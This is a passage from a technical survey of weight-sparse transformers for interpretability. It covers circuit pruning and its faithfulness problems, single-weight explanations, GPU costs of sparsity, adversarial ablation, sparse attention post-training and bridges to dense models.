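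These predictions are better evidence than a small circuit alone, because pruning had not selected the circuit for making these mistakes. The match with the depth channel matters most, since many other mechanisms could also fail on long lists. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, and they may average brackets in the same way, but the failure alone does not show that.

The circuit is also more complicated than this description. The simplified diagram has seven nodes and four edges, but the researchers left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons and rescaled two of the remaining signals to compensate. They believe the omitted parts mostly amplify signals already present. When they replaced one omitted depth signal with a scaled copy of the earlier depth signal, the loss on ordinary code rose by 0.0007. It rose by 0.004 when they set the omitted signal to zero. The six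 channels in the explanation have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the omitted parts have another 1,217. Finding this circuit without a task to start from would probably be hard.

The third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code gives it a value. When the name appears again, another head uses it to find that place and copy back the type. Gao and colleagues regard this as a partial explanation. The circuit's seven attention channels have 100 edges to the rest of the network.

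### Reading one weight at a time

The hand-studied circuits cover a tiny part of each model and a narrow set of prompts. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead sampled non-zero weights from the MLP blocks. They set each weight to zero and found the places in general text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short Python rule to describe those places, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`".

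To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. This had to recover at least 75% of the effect of removing the weight everywhere, and restoring it only where the rule did not apply could recover at most 25%. They also rejected rules that applied to more than half of all tokens. The table shows the share of weights with a successful rule, first on one new sample of text and then under a stricter test over ten samples.

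| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. OpenAI's model was trained on Python code, where simple rules about single tokens may work better. Changing which language model wrote the rules shifted the results by up to 30 percentage points, but the four models stayed in the same order.

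Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that people can interpret the great majority of weights in the sparse models, but they include the weights that are zero, which need no explanation. Any model with 99% of its weights at zero would be at least 99% interpretable by that standard. About 85% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's model failed the stricter test.

Some rules may have failed because they were too simple. One weight in a quote-closing circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. A rule based only on the current token scored −0.98, where 1 is perfect, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. Adding the previous eight tokens to the rule raised the score to 0.83. Other weights may depend on meaning or on text much further back, which these rules cannot express. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

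### The trade-off between loss and circuit size

Gao and colleagues found that removing more weights from a network of fixed size made its circuits smaller but raised its loss. Widening the network while keeping the same number of non-zero weights reduced both circuit size and loss. A wider network has more places to put its connections and fewer connections per neuron (half as many on average if the number of neurons doubles).

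Training for longer did not have the same benefit. It lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

Wider networks use more memory and computing time because the zeros are still stored and processed. With one non-zero weight in a thousand, an ordinary matrix multiplication does 999 useless multiplications for each useful one. This largely explains the estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. Dead neurons add to the waste. To limit their number, the program leaves most neurons with at least four non-zero weights, but this raises the loss and may keep some useless neurons alive.

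### Why GPUs handle scattered zeros badly

GPUs, the chips that run most neural networks, get most of their speed from tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of adjacent numbers at once. A program could skip the zeros, but non-zero weights scattered through a matrix do not form such blocks, and fetching them one by one is slow.

The GPU's general-purpose cores can process scattered weights, but they are much slower than its tensor cores. On Nvidia's H100, the tensor cores can do about 989 trillion operations per second and the general-purpose cores about 60 trillion, so they have to skip about 94% of the work to break even. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that the general-purpose cores were faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were non-zero.

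Newer tensor cores can skip some zeros if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero (a 2:4 pattern). A very sparse matrix meets this condition almost everywhere, but the hardware still reserves space for two weights in every four, so it can at most double the speed. *Compression Trinity* (2026) describes how the pattern can also fail during training, because the backward pass, which calculates the gradient, swaps the matrix's rows and columns. Every row can have two zeros in each group of four while some columns have none.

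Research on making models more efficient has run into similar problems. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* that when about half the weights were zero, no earlier sparse method was faster than ordinary multiplication. One reason is that the program also has to store the position of each non-zero weight, which can take as much space as the weight itself. With their own storage format, sparse multiplication was faster than ordinary multiplication.

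Sparse activations have also brought much smaller speedups than the number of zeros suggests. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained language models in which over 99% of the MLP activations were zero. With specially written GPU programs, the models trained up to 21.9% faster and ran up to 20.5% faster.

Weight-sparse models are harder to speed up in training than in use. Each weight matrix requires three large multiplications per training step. One produces the layer's output, another passes the gradient back to earlier layers, and the third calculates how to change the weights. The first two involve the sparse matrix and could skip its zeros. The third multiplies activations by gradients, both mostly non-zero, and has to produce a result for the zero weights too, because any of them might become non-zero again. If the three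 multiplications take equally long, eliminating the time spent on the first two would make the three together only three times faster. AdamW also stores running averages for every weight, which takes up memory, and discarding most of these averages made training noticeably worse.

Gao and colleagues think better software could reduce these inefficiencies considerably. But they argue that even a chip designed for scattered weights could not match dense hardware, because the wiring to send any weight anywhere would take up space that a dense chip can use for arithmetic.

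### Beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights

The method has so far worked only for small models. Gao and colleagues write that going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable remains a challenge. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. The team hopes eventually to train a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, but doubts that anyone will train the most capable models this way. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train a new model a downside that the team accepts in exchange for clean circuits.

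A smaller model could still help people understand larger ones if both solve problems in similar ways. Some indirect evidence suggests they do. Tokens that are hard for sparse models to predict tend to be hard for dense models too, with a correlation of 0.93 between their losses on individual tokens, according to notes on Gao's talk. Two dense models that differ only in their random seeds have a correlation of 0.94. But some tokens are hard for any model, so similar losses are weak evidence of similar circuits. The team has also begun to link sparse models directly to dense ones through trained "bridges".

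More complex behaviour will probably need much larger circuits. Even in the small models, circuits for the harder tasks contain polysemantic nodes and concepts spread over several nodes. Gao and colleagues suggest that much wider networks might solve this, or that a little superposition may be useful to a network. They expect to need automated tools for large circuits, and they accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

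Edge counts also don't capture everything that makes a circuit easy to understand. A person can explain a node that is only ever on or off by saying when it is on, but if the node's exact value matters, the explanation has to account for that too. When the researchers replaced the activations in their circuits with two-valued switches, many tasks still worked, but the results varied a lot. The depth channel in the bracket circuit, for instance, has different values outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one. Models with more non-zero weights generally worked better with the switches, even though their circuits were larger, so the two measures of interpretability rank the models differently.

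The researchers also acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test of faithfulness. This test replaces the activations outside a circuit with values from other texts instead of a fixed average, and swaps activations that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, neither change should affect the model's performance on the task. In early experiments, maintaining performance under the first change alone was much harder than with fixed averages.

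## Do the extracted circuits show what the sparse model computes?

A pruning program searches for a small set of nodes that gives the right answers on one task. The search doesn't favour the nodes that the full model relies on, so the program may find nodes that produce the same answers in a different way. Drori, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested for this in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* by training new weight-sparse models, pruning them with nearly the same method as Gao and colleagues, and comparing each circuit with the model it came from.

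### What Drori reproduced

The models have two layers and learned from SimpleStories, a collection of computer-generated children's stories. One model is dense. In the three sparse ones, the share of non-zero weights ranges from one in 64 to one in 500. Drori used three tasks:

| Task | Example | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | "when mia was at the park," | "she" |
| Names | "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | "him" |
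| Question marks | "why do you want that key" | "?" |

Sparse models clearly had smaller circuits on only two tasks, pronouns and names. On question marks, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. Drori's comparison is rougher than OpenAI's, which matched a sparse and a dense model by loss on ordinary code. Drori did not match the models' sizes, which range from 0.5 to 1.4 million non-zero weights.

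The circuits also looked understandable. In the name task, part of the circuit seems to choose the pronoun in a sensible way. One node is positive when the first name is female and negative when it is male, and it lowers the score of "him". It gets the name's gender through an attention head that gives most weight to the start of the prompt, where the first name is.

### How the circuits differ from the model

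Drori then made the pronoun task nonsensical by requiring the next word to be "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". About 30 nodes were enough to bring the loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the required word. The model had no reason to learn this rule, so the circuit can't explain anything the model normally does.

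The ordinary pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss, which Drori finds somewhat reassuring. Part of the nonsense circuit may also be genuine, since the model has to detect whether a name is male or female. But the search can choose from more than $10^{87}$ possible sets of 30 nodes out of 10,000, and earlier researchers found that masking parts of an image network could give good results even when its weights were random.

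A second problem concerns attention. In one pronoun circuit, all the attention nodes belong to a single head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit contains none of the head's query or key nodes, so the head gives every token the same weight. It still works because the value nodes that remain are strongly active on names and almost silent elsewhere, so averaging over all the tokens passes on little except the name. The circuit therefore leaves out how the full model finds the name. (Fixing the queries and keys at their averages, as Gao and colleagues do, would not bring the pattern back, because every token would then have the same key.)

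Some nodes also changed their role. Drori gives three examples:

| Task | Node in the pruned circuit | Same node in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Names | At the last token, shows the first name's gender | At the last token, does not depend on the first name |
| Question marks | Separates questions from statements | Does not separate them |

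The first case is the mildest, because the node's value is higher for male names than for female names both before and after pruning. Pruning may have removed an input that raises the value for every name. The other two are more serious, because a person who labelled those nodes from the pruned circuit would give them functions they don't have in the model.

The last test used prompts that the pruning program had not seen. In the name task, Drori pruned only on prompts whose two names had opposite genders. Two rules fit such prompts equally well, and they disagree when both names have the same gender:

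| Prompt | Match the first name | Use the opposite gender to the second name |
|---|---|---|
| "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | him | him |
| "when leo went to the shop, peter urged" | him | her |

The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it must mostly match the first name. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 of the circuits reached the target loss. Many of these got almost every same-gender prompt wrong, which means they used the second rule.

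Including same-gender prompts in the pruning data would probably fix this failure, but a researcher would first have to think of the second rule. The result also shows that two runs with the same settings can produce circuits that behave in opposite ways on new prompts.

### How removed parts can cancel out

Pruning removes many parts at once, so a small circuit can mislead if the effects of the removed parts cancel. Suppose three nodes contribute to a model's choice between two answers. Node K adds 2 to the right answer's lead, node A adds 3 and node B subtracts 3. A lead of $d$ gives the right answer a probability of $1/(1+e^{-d})$.

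| Nodes removed | Lead | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 3 − 3 = 2 | 0.88 |
| A and B | 2 | 0.88 |
| Only A | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0.27 |
| Only B | 2 + 3 = 5 | 0.99 |

The pruning program can remove A and B together without changing the answer, leaving a circuit of K alone. But removing only A would make the model give the wrong answer, so an explanation that mentions only K leaves out two nodes that matter. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that both parts of such a pair should count as important.

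The program can also remove only B, which produces a circuit that is more confident than the model. It can search thousands of nodes for a combination that happens to favour the required answer. This would help explain how a circuit can be found for a nonsense task.

### How normalisation can amplify a weak signal

Pruning also reduces the magnitude of the residual stream, because fewer nodes write to it. Just before the model predicts a token, a LayerNorm rescales the stream to a standard magnitude. As in the SoLU models, this can make a weak signal strong again.

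Suppose the stream has four channels and the first one favours the right answer. In the full model the stream is (1, 5, −5, −1), and in the pruned model it is (0.5, 0.1, −0.1, −0.5). Both have an average of zero, so LayerNorm only divides them by their standard deviations, 3.61 and 0.361:

$$\text{full: } \frac{1}{3.61} \approx 0.28, \qquad \text{pruned: } \frac{0.5}{0.361} \approx 1.39$$

The pruned circuit writes half as much to the first channel, but after normalisation its signal is five times as strong. The circuit can therefore get a low loss with only a few of the nodes that support the right answer.

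Drori tested this by freezing the scales, so that the pruned model divided by the same numbers as the full model. In the example, the pruned signal would then be 0.5/3.61 ≈ 0.14, half the original. As expected, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

But freezing did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. In the name task, it helped circuits from a model with 3,072 channels on same-gender prompts but made circuits from a model with 1,024 channels worse. The second result surprised Drori. It may be partly luck, because Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and reused them for all 100 runs.

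### Whether pruning or training is at fault

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and that the results have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is promising. That seems right, because a sparse model could be easy to understand even if one method of extracting circuits from it gives the wrong answer. But the main evidence that sparse models are easier to understand is the size of their pruned circuits. Drori therefore wants someone to find a good measure of faithfulness, change the pruning method to satisfy it, and check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

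The results also do not transfer directly to OpenAI's circuits. Gao and colleagues fix removed nodes at their averages, whereas Drori set them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later suspected that using averages would have made the circuits more faithful but added about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Another researcher commented on the post that their team had generally found smaller circuits with averages. Some of OpenAI's evidence does not depend on pruning. For example, Gao and colleagues used their explanation of the bracket circuit to predict correctly that the full model would make mistakes on long lists.

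Choosing a measure of faithfulness is difficult. Drori ranked nodes by how much the loss rose when each was removed, then counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly, but the missing nodes were often active on most tokens in no recognisable pattern. Drori suspects that these nodes mainly keep activations in their usual range, much as a constant would. If so, leaving them out may not be a serious fault.

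Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, argue more generally that more than one circuit can preserve the same behaviour. They trained dense and weight-sparse transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs, then compared circuits from a dense model with circuits from one in which 75% of the weights were zero. Groups of connections overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than they would by chance. The ten highest-ranked attention heads overlapped much more, but many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when they broke the ties at random.

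A claim that two models share a circuit may depend on how a program breaks ties, which matters if sparse models are to help people understand dense ones. However, Sheng and Fu's sparse model still has a quarter of its weights, far more than OpenAI's.

Methods for explaining finished models may have similar problems. Drori would like researchers to test attribution graphs, which show how parts of a model influence one another on a given prompt. Researchers often build these graphs with cross-layer transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate a model's MLP blocks. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a small logical model whose true circuit was known, the transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same answers. This error arises during the transcoder's training, before anyone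 prunes the graph.

### Removing parts in random or worst-case combinations

If the parts outside a circuit really don't matter, removing any combination of them should leave the answer unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, build this test into a method for explaining ordinary dense models. They split a model's weight matrices into many simple pieces and train a second network to estimate how much each piece matters on a given input, as a number $g$ from 0 to 1. They then multiply each piece by

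$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r$$

where $r$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with $g = 1$ always stays at full strength. A piece with $g = 0$ can stay, disappear or become weaker, depending on $r$. The explanation is good if the model's output stays nearly the same for every choice of $r$.

The researchers can't try every choice of $r$, so for random ablation they draw each $r$ at random, and for adversarial ablation they use the gradient to search for the values of $r$ that do the most damage.

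In the example with nodes K, A and B, if the explanation keeps only K, the lead becomes $2 + 3r_A - 3r_B$. It falls below zero only if $r_B$ exceeds $r_A$ by more than two thirds, which happens in one random draw out of 18. The adversarial search would find $r_A = 0$ and $r_B = 1$, where the lead is −1.

Bushnaq and colleagues tried both tests on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They looked for the pieces responsible, first by removing everything else and then by pruning under random and adversarial ablation. The table gives the probability of "her" for the two resulting explanations.

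| Pieces in the explanation | Other pieces removed | Others weakened at random | Worst combination found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

In the explanation with six pieces, some pieces carry the information that a princess is female, and the others respond to the verb "lost". The same six also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But they make "her" much more likely than the full model does, and the prediction fails under adversarial ablation. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six pieces can produce "her" but do not suppress the parts of the model that favour other words.

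Random ablation did not expose the problem. Pruning with random ablation alone gave an explanation of 14 pieces, which also fell below 0.0005 in the adversarial test.

Adversarial ablation can also mislead, because an unrestricted search can make a good explanation fail by exploiting noise. Suppose 1,000 unused parts have tiny effects on the answer, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01. These effects cancel, so removing all the parts changes nothing. But if the search removes only the negative ones, the remaining 500 add 5 to the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues make this harder by requiring the search to use the same values of $r$ for a whole batch of texts, so that it cannot exploit chance effects in a single text.

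The result also depends on how long the search runs. The researchers measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, with zero meaning no change. The change was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. They have no satisfying answer to how much searching an explanation should withstand, but suggest considering which removals people would realistically make when they study or edit a model.

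Explanations that pass the test are large. The researchers did not try to understand all 150 pieces behind the prediction "her", and even those pieces do not fully account for it. That model was dense, so a weight-sparse one might need fewer. But a circuit that chooses a pronoun with about ten nodes may be that small partly because the test was lenient.

### Testing one weight at a time

The study of single weights by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoids several of these problems because it removes one weight at a time and leaves the rest of the model running. For each weight, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, generates 100 Python rules to predict when the weight matters. A program keeps the highest-scoring rule and tests it on new text.

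The score compares three versions of the model. Suppose that removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.00040. Removing it everywhere except where the rule applies raises the loss by 0.00004, and removing it only where the rule applies raises the loss by 0.00038. Then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{0.00004}{0.00040} = 0.90, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{0.00038}{0.00040} = 0.05$$

Recovery is the share of the weight's effect that occurs where the rule applies, and the inverse is the share that occurs elsewhere. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75, and this one scores 0.90. A rule that picked 40% of tokens at random would have a recovery of about 0.4 and an inverse of about 0.6, so it would score about 0.4. Rules may apply to at most half of all tokens, so a random rule would score about 0.5 or less.

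Testing on new text matters because the best of 100 rules may fit the first text by luck. On that first text, rules passed for 37.3% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 21.4% in Drori's. The figures for the two dense models were 13.2% (Drori's) and 12.0% (Pythia-70m). In the stricter test over ten new samples, the sparse models kept a little under half of these passes, while the dense models kept only about 11% and 3% of theirs. (The study's conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives the higher shares from a single new sample.)

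Weights with large effects passed the stricter test more often. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights that changed the loss by at least 0.0001 passed it.

This approach avoids the main faults that Drori found in pruning. It does not search for a convenient set of parts to remove, so effects cannot cancel as those of A and B do, and removing A alone would show that it matters. Almost all of the network keeps its normal activations, so nodes have little chance to take on new roles, and LayerNorm does not receive a greatly reduced signal that it would scale up. The rules also have to work on general text, not just on prompts written for one task.

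However, removing one weight at a time can make useful weights look unimportant. If two weights do the same job and either is enough on its own, removing just one changes very little. The rules also do not show how weights combine into a circuit, so the study supports sparse training without showing that any pruned circuit is faithful.

The method can still show how weights work together within a neuron. One neuron in Drori's sparse model is active on speech verbs such as "said" and "whispered". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 strongest of its 86 non-zero input weights. Six raise its activation on speech verbs, three lower it on similar verbs such as "thought" and "believed", and seven respond to commas and full stops. The neuron's activations alone would not reveal these separate roles. However, some of the rules for the 20 weights did not pass, and the other 66 weights had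 effects too small to measure.

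## Making an already trained model sparse

Training a sparse model from scratch takes a lot of compute. Making a trained dense model sparse can take much less, because the model has already learned its abilities. This could also help explain models that people already use, provided the sparse version still works the way the original did.

### Refitting the last layer

The last layer of an image classifier gives each class a score by multiplying the activations of the layer before it (the features) by weights and adding them up. In ResNet-50, 2,048 features feed 1,000 classes, so this layer has about two million weights. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the trained features and refitted only these weights, using a penalty called the elastic net:

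$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \lambda\left(\alpha \sum_i |\beta_i| + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_i \beta_i^2\right)$$

The $\beta_i$ are the weights, and $\alpha$ sets the mix of the two parts. The first part is an L1 penalty, which on its own might arbitrarily select just one of several features that carry similar information. The second part makes such features enter the layer together.

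Wong and colleagues started with $\lambda$ so large that every weight was zero, then lowered it in 100 steps. This produced a series of layers from empty to nearly dense, and they kept the sparsest one whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, computing the series took about six hours on one GPU.

About 20 features per class were enough for an accurate ImageNet classifier. The table shows accuracy on four tasks, first using the whole layer and then using only the features with the largest weights (ten for images, five for text).

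| Task | Dense layer | Dense, largest weights only | Sparse layer | Sparse, largest weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.0% | 58.5% | 72.2% | 69.8% |
| Ten kinds of place | 83.3% | 83.6% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 91.5% | 53.1% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Toxic comments | 83.3% | 55.4% | 82.5% | 82.3% |

Looking only at the largest weights of a dense layer can be very misleading. On film reviews, the top five features do little better than guessing, while the remaining features reach 91.3% accuracy. Many small contributions can outweigh a few large ones. If ten features each add 0.1 to a score and the other 2,038 each add 0.005, the small ones supply 91% of the total.

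Wong and colleagues tested whether people understood the sparse layer better than the dense one by recruiting workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers saw computer-generated pictures of five features that a layer uses for some class, along with their weights. Without being told the class, they chose which of three photographs the model thought most likely to belong to it. They were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the dense one, compared with 33.3% for guessing. For the sparse layer, they were still right 57.3% of the time when the correct photograph came from a different class, so they were predicting the model's output and not just recognising the object.

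The improvement comes from using fewer features per class, since the features themselves are the same in both cases. Five features reveal more about a layer that uses 39 per class than about one that uses 2,048. This experiment used a different classifier from the one in the table. Features of ordinary image networks are often hard to picture, so the researchers chose a network trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input. With its sparse layer, that network had an accuracy of 57.7%.

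The sparse layer also helped find a fault in Debiased-BERT, a toxicity classifier that developers had retrained to stop treating mentions of religions and other identity groups as signs of toxicity. The layer showed that the classifier now treated such words as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to toxic comments changed the prediction to non-toxic 74.4% of the time with the sparse layer and 62.2% with the original dense one. This is good evidence that a refitted layer can reveal something true of the original model, although someone still has to check each finding on the original.

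Wong and colleagues could correct over 30% of the sparse ImageNet classifier's mistakes by setting a single feature to zero in each case. People shown the misclassified photographs judged that the feature's pattern was present in 71% of them, compared with 17% for a random feature. But the method doesn't explain how the network computes its features, and nearly all of the network's computation happens before the last layer. A feature may also be polysemantic, which would make even a short list of features hard to interpret.

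### Closing most attention connections

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, changed language models throughout their depth, but only in how tokens exchange information. Ordinary attention gives every earlier token a positive weight, so a token receives at least a little from all of them. Draye and colleagues added a gate $A_{ij}$ to each connection, which multiplies its attention weight by 0 or 1. The gate opens at random with a probability that depends on the match between the query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$:

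$$P(A_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The gate opens 95% of the time for a match of 3 and 0.25% of the time for a match of −6. The gates reuse the model's own queries and keys, so they need no new weights and the trained model can be loaded as it is. As with the random gates of Louizos and colleagues, training can lower the expected number of open gates, which is the sum of these probabilities.

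Most sparse training adds a penalty and accepts whatever loss results. Draye and colleagues instead fixed the highest acceptable loss, $\tau$, and removed as many connections as they could without exceeding it:

$$\min_\theta \sum_\ell \mathbb{E}|A_\ell| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\mathbb{E}|A_\ell|$ for the expected number of open gates in layer $\ell$. In practice, they solved

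$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\, \min_\theta \left[\sum_\ell \mathbb{E}|A_\ell| + \lambda\,(\text{loss} - \tau)\right]$$

The program alternates between adjusting the weights and adjusting $\lambda$, which here multiplies the prediction loss. If $\tau$ is 3.50 and the loss is 3.45, $\lambda$ falls, so closing gates matters more. If the loss rises to 3.55, $\lambda$ rises and the model recovers its accuracy before losing more connections. Adjusting $\lambda$ during training removes the need to guess the right penalty strength in advance.

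| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Highest acceptable loss, τ | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention connections left | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one H100 GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their target loss. The targets allow a rise of 0.02 over the original loss for GPT-2 and 0.04 for OLMo, which corresponds to perplexities about 2% and 4% higher, though Draye and colleagues describe this as retaining the original loss. The increase is small given that more than 99% of the connections were closed. GPT-2 keeps fewer than ten connections per attention head in a 64-token text. A top-k rule could not keep so few, because even $k = 1$ would keep one connection for every token.

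To measure circuits, the researchers compared pairs of prompts such as "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13" and the same sentence with 1301. They ranked attention heads by how much the model's preference for a correct answer changed when they replaced a head's activation with the one from the other prompt. They then counted how many top-ranked heads they had to leave running to keep 90% of that preference. Copying a string of letters took 9 heads in the sparse GPT-2 and 61 in the original. On the other tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer individual connections.

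The reduction in heads is more informative than the reduction in connections, because the sparse models have over 200 times fewer open connections to begin with, so their circuits were bound to contain few connections. The ranking also treats each head separately, so it cannot search for convenient combinations as a pruning program can. But freezing most heads at once may change what the remaining ones do, as Drori found with pruned circuits.

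Sparse attention also simplifies attribution graphs. For the prompt `The opposite of "large" is "`, five heads accounted for 80% of the influence of "large" on the prediction "small" in the sparse GPT-2, compared with more than forty in the original. Building the graphs took minutes instead of hours, because a closed connection has no effect and needs no calculation. The graphs still use a cross-layer transcoder in place of the MLP blocks, so any errors in the transcoder remain.

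Barez and colleagues name the need to fine-tune a trained model as the main limitation of this approach. For anyone who wants to explain the original model, a bigger limitation is that fine-tuning changes how the model works. In GPT-2, only 40 to 50% of the most important heads for a task were the same before and after. For individual connections, the overlap was 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues consider this change expected, since they aim to reorganise the computation into something simpler. Their circuits therefore explain a model that behaves much like GPT-2, and can at best suggest hypotheses about GPT-2 itself.

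The MLP blocks also stay dense. An open connection shows which token the information came from, but a person still has to work out what the information was and what the neurons did with it.

### Training a sparse partner for a dense model

Gao and colleagues left the dense model unchanged and trained a weight-sparse model beside it, along with maps between the two that they call bridges. A bridge sits before each attention or MLP block. Its encoder, $f_i$, converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's with a matrix multiplication and then a top-k step. Its decoder, $g_i$, is a matrix that converts in the other direction. Each bridge is thus a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's residual channels.

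The sparse model learns to predict text as usual, with three extra loss terms. Let $h_i^d$ and $h_i^s$ be the residual streams of the dense and sparse models before block $i$, and let $D_i$ and $S_i$ be the part of each model from block $i$ through to its predictions. Let $y^d$ be the dense model's predictions.

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^d),\, h_i^s\big) + \mathrm{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^s),\, h_i^d\big)$$

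$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^d,\, S_i(f_i(h_i^d))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_3 = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^d,\, D_i(g_i(h_i^s))\big)$$

NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the target, and KL measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. $\mathcal{L}_1$ trains the bridges to translate accurately in both directions. For $\mathcal{L}_2$, the program runs the dense model up to block $i$, translates its stream and runs the rest of the sparse model on the result. For $\mathcal{L}_3$, it starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one. In both cases, the output should match the dense model's own predictions.

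These last two terms matter because a translation can be accurate on average and still lose the small part of the stream that determines the next token. Ideally, the models would be interchangeable at every block, but a four-layer model has eight blocks, which gives $2^8 = 256$ possible mixtures, so Gao and colleagues train only on mixtures that switch between the models once.

They tested the bridges by steering, which means changing an activation to see whether the model's behaviour changes too. They pruned the sparse model to find a circuit for a task and picked a channel that seemed to represent something relevant. They then measured how the channel's activation differed between two prompts and used the bridge to turn that difference into a change to the dense model's activations. Suppose the channel's activation is 2 in a double-quoted string and −2 in a single-quoted one, so the change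 from double to single is −4. If the bridge gives this channel weights of 0.5, 0 and −0.25 on three dense channels, the full change to those channels is −2, 0 and 1. They also tried weaker versions of each change.

Both tests used the same four-layer dense model, paired with a different four-layer sparse model in each. In the first test, the dense model received a double-quoted string, and steering the channel for quotation mark type steeply raised the probability of a closing single quotation mark.

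The second test used lines of Python ending in `True`, where a colon should follow `while True` and a new line should follow `return True`. One channel in the sparse model was strongly negative throughout lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which end in a colon. The researchers gave the dense model code ending in `return True` and steered this channel towards its value for `while True`. A colon became more likely, but less steeply than in the first test. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a partial edit of the dense model's representation of the line. The dense model may also store that information in places that this channel does not reach.

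The tests show that a single readable channel can correspond to a direction in the dense model that affects its output. They are weaker evidence that both models reach the answer by the same steps. $\mathcal{L}_3$ trains the decoder to produce dense activations that lead to the right prediction. The decoder could learn to do this even if the dense model normally works out the type of quotation mark differently. The researchers picked both channels by hand and call the results preliminary.

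Even with bridges, the sparse model still has to be trained, which takes compute. Gao and colleagues suggest using less compute by training it only on a narrow and important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. The rest of the dense model's behaviour would then remain unexplained.

### Splitting each weight matrix in two

A cheaper route works directly on the trained weights. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a dense weight matrix $W$ with the product of two sparse ones, $A$ and $B$. They look for the pair that best reproduces the matrix's outputs on typical inputs $h$, with a limit of $K$ on the number of non-zero weights:

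$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert hW - hAB \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert A\rVert_0 + \lVert B\rVert_0 \le K$$

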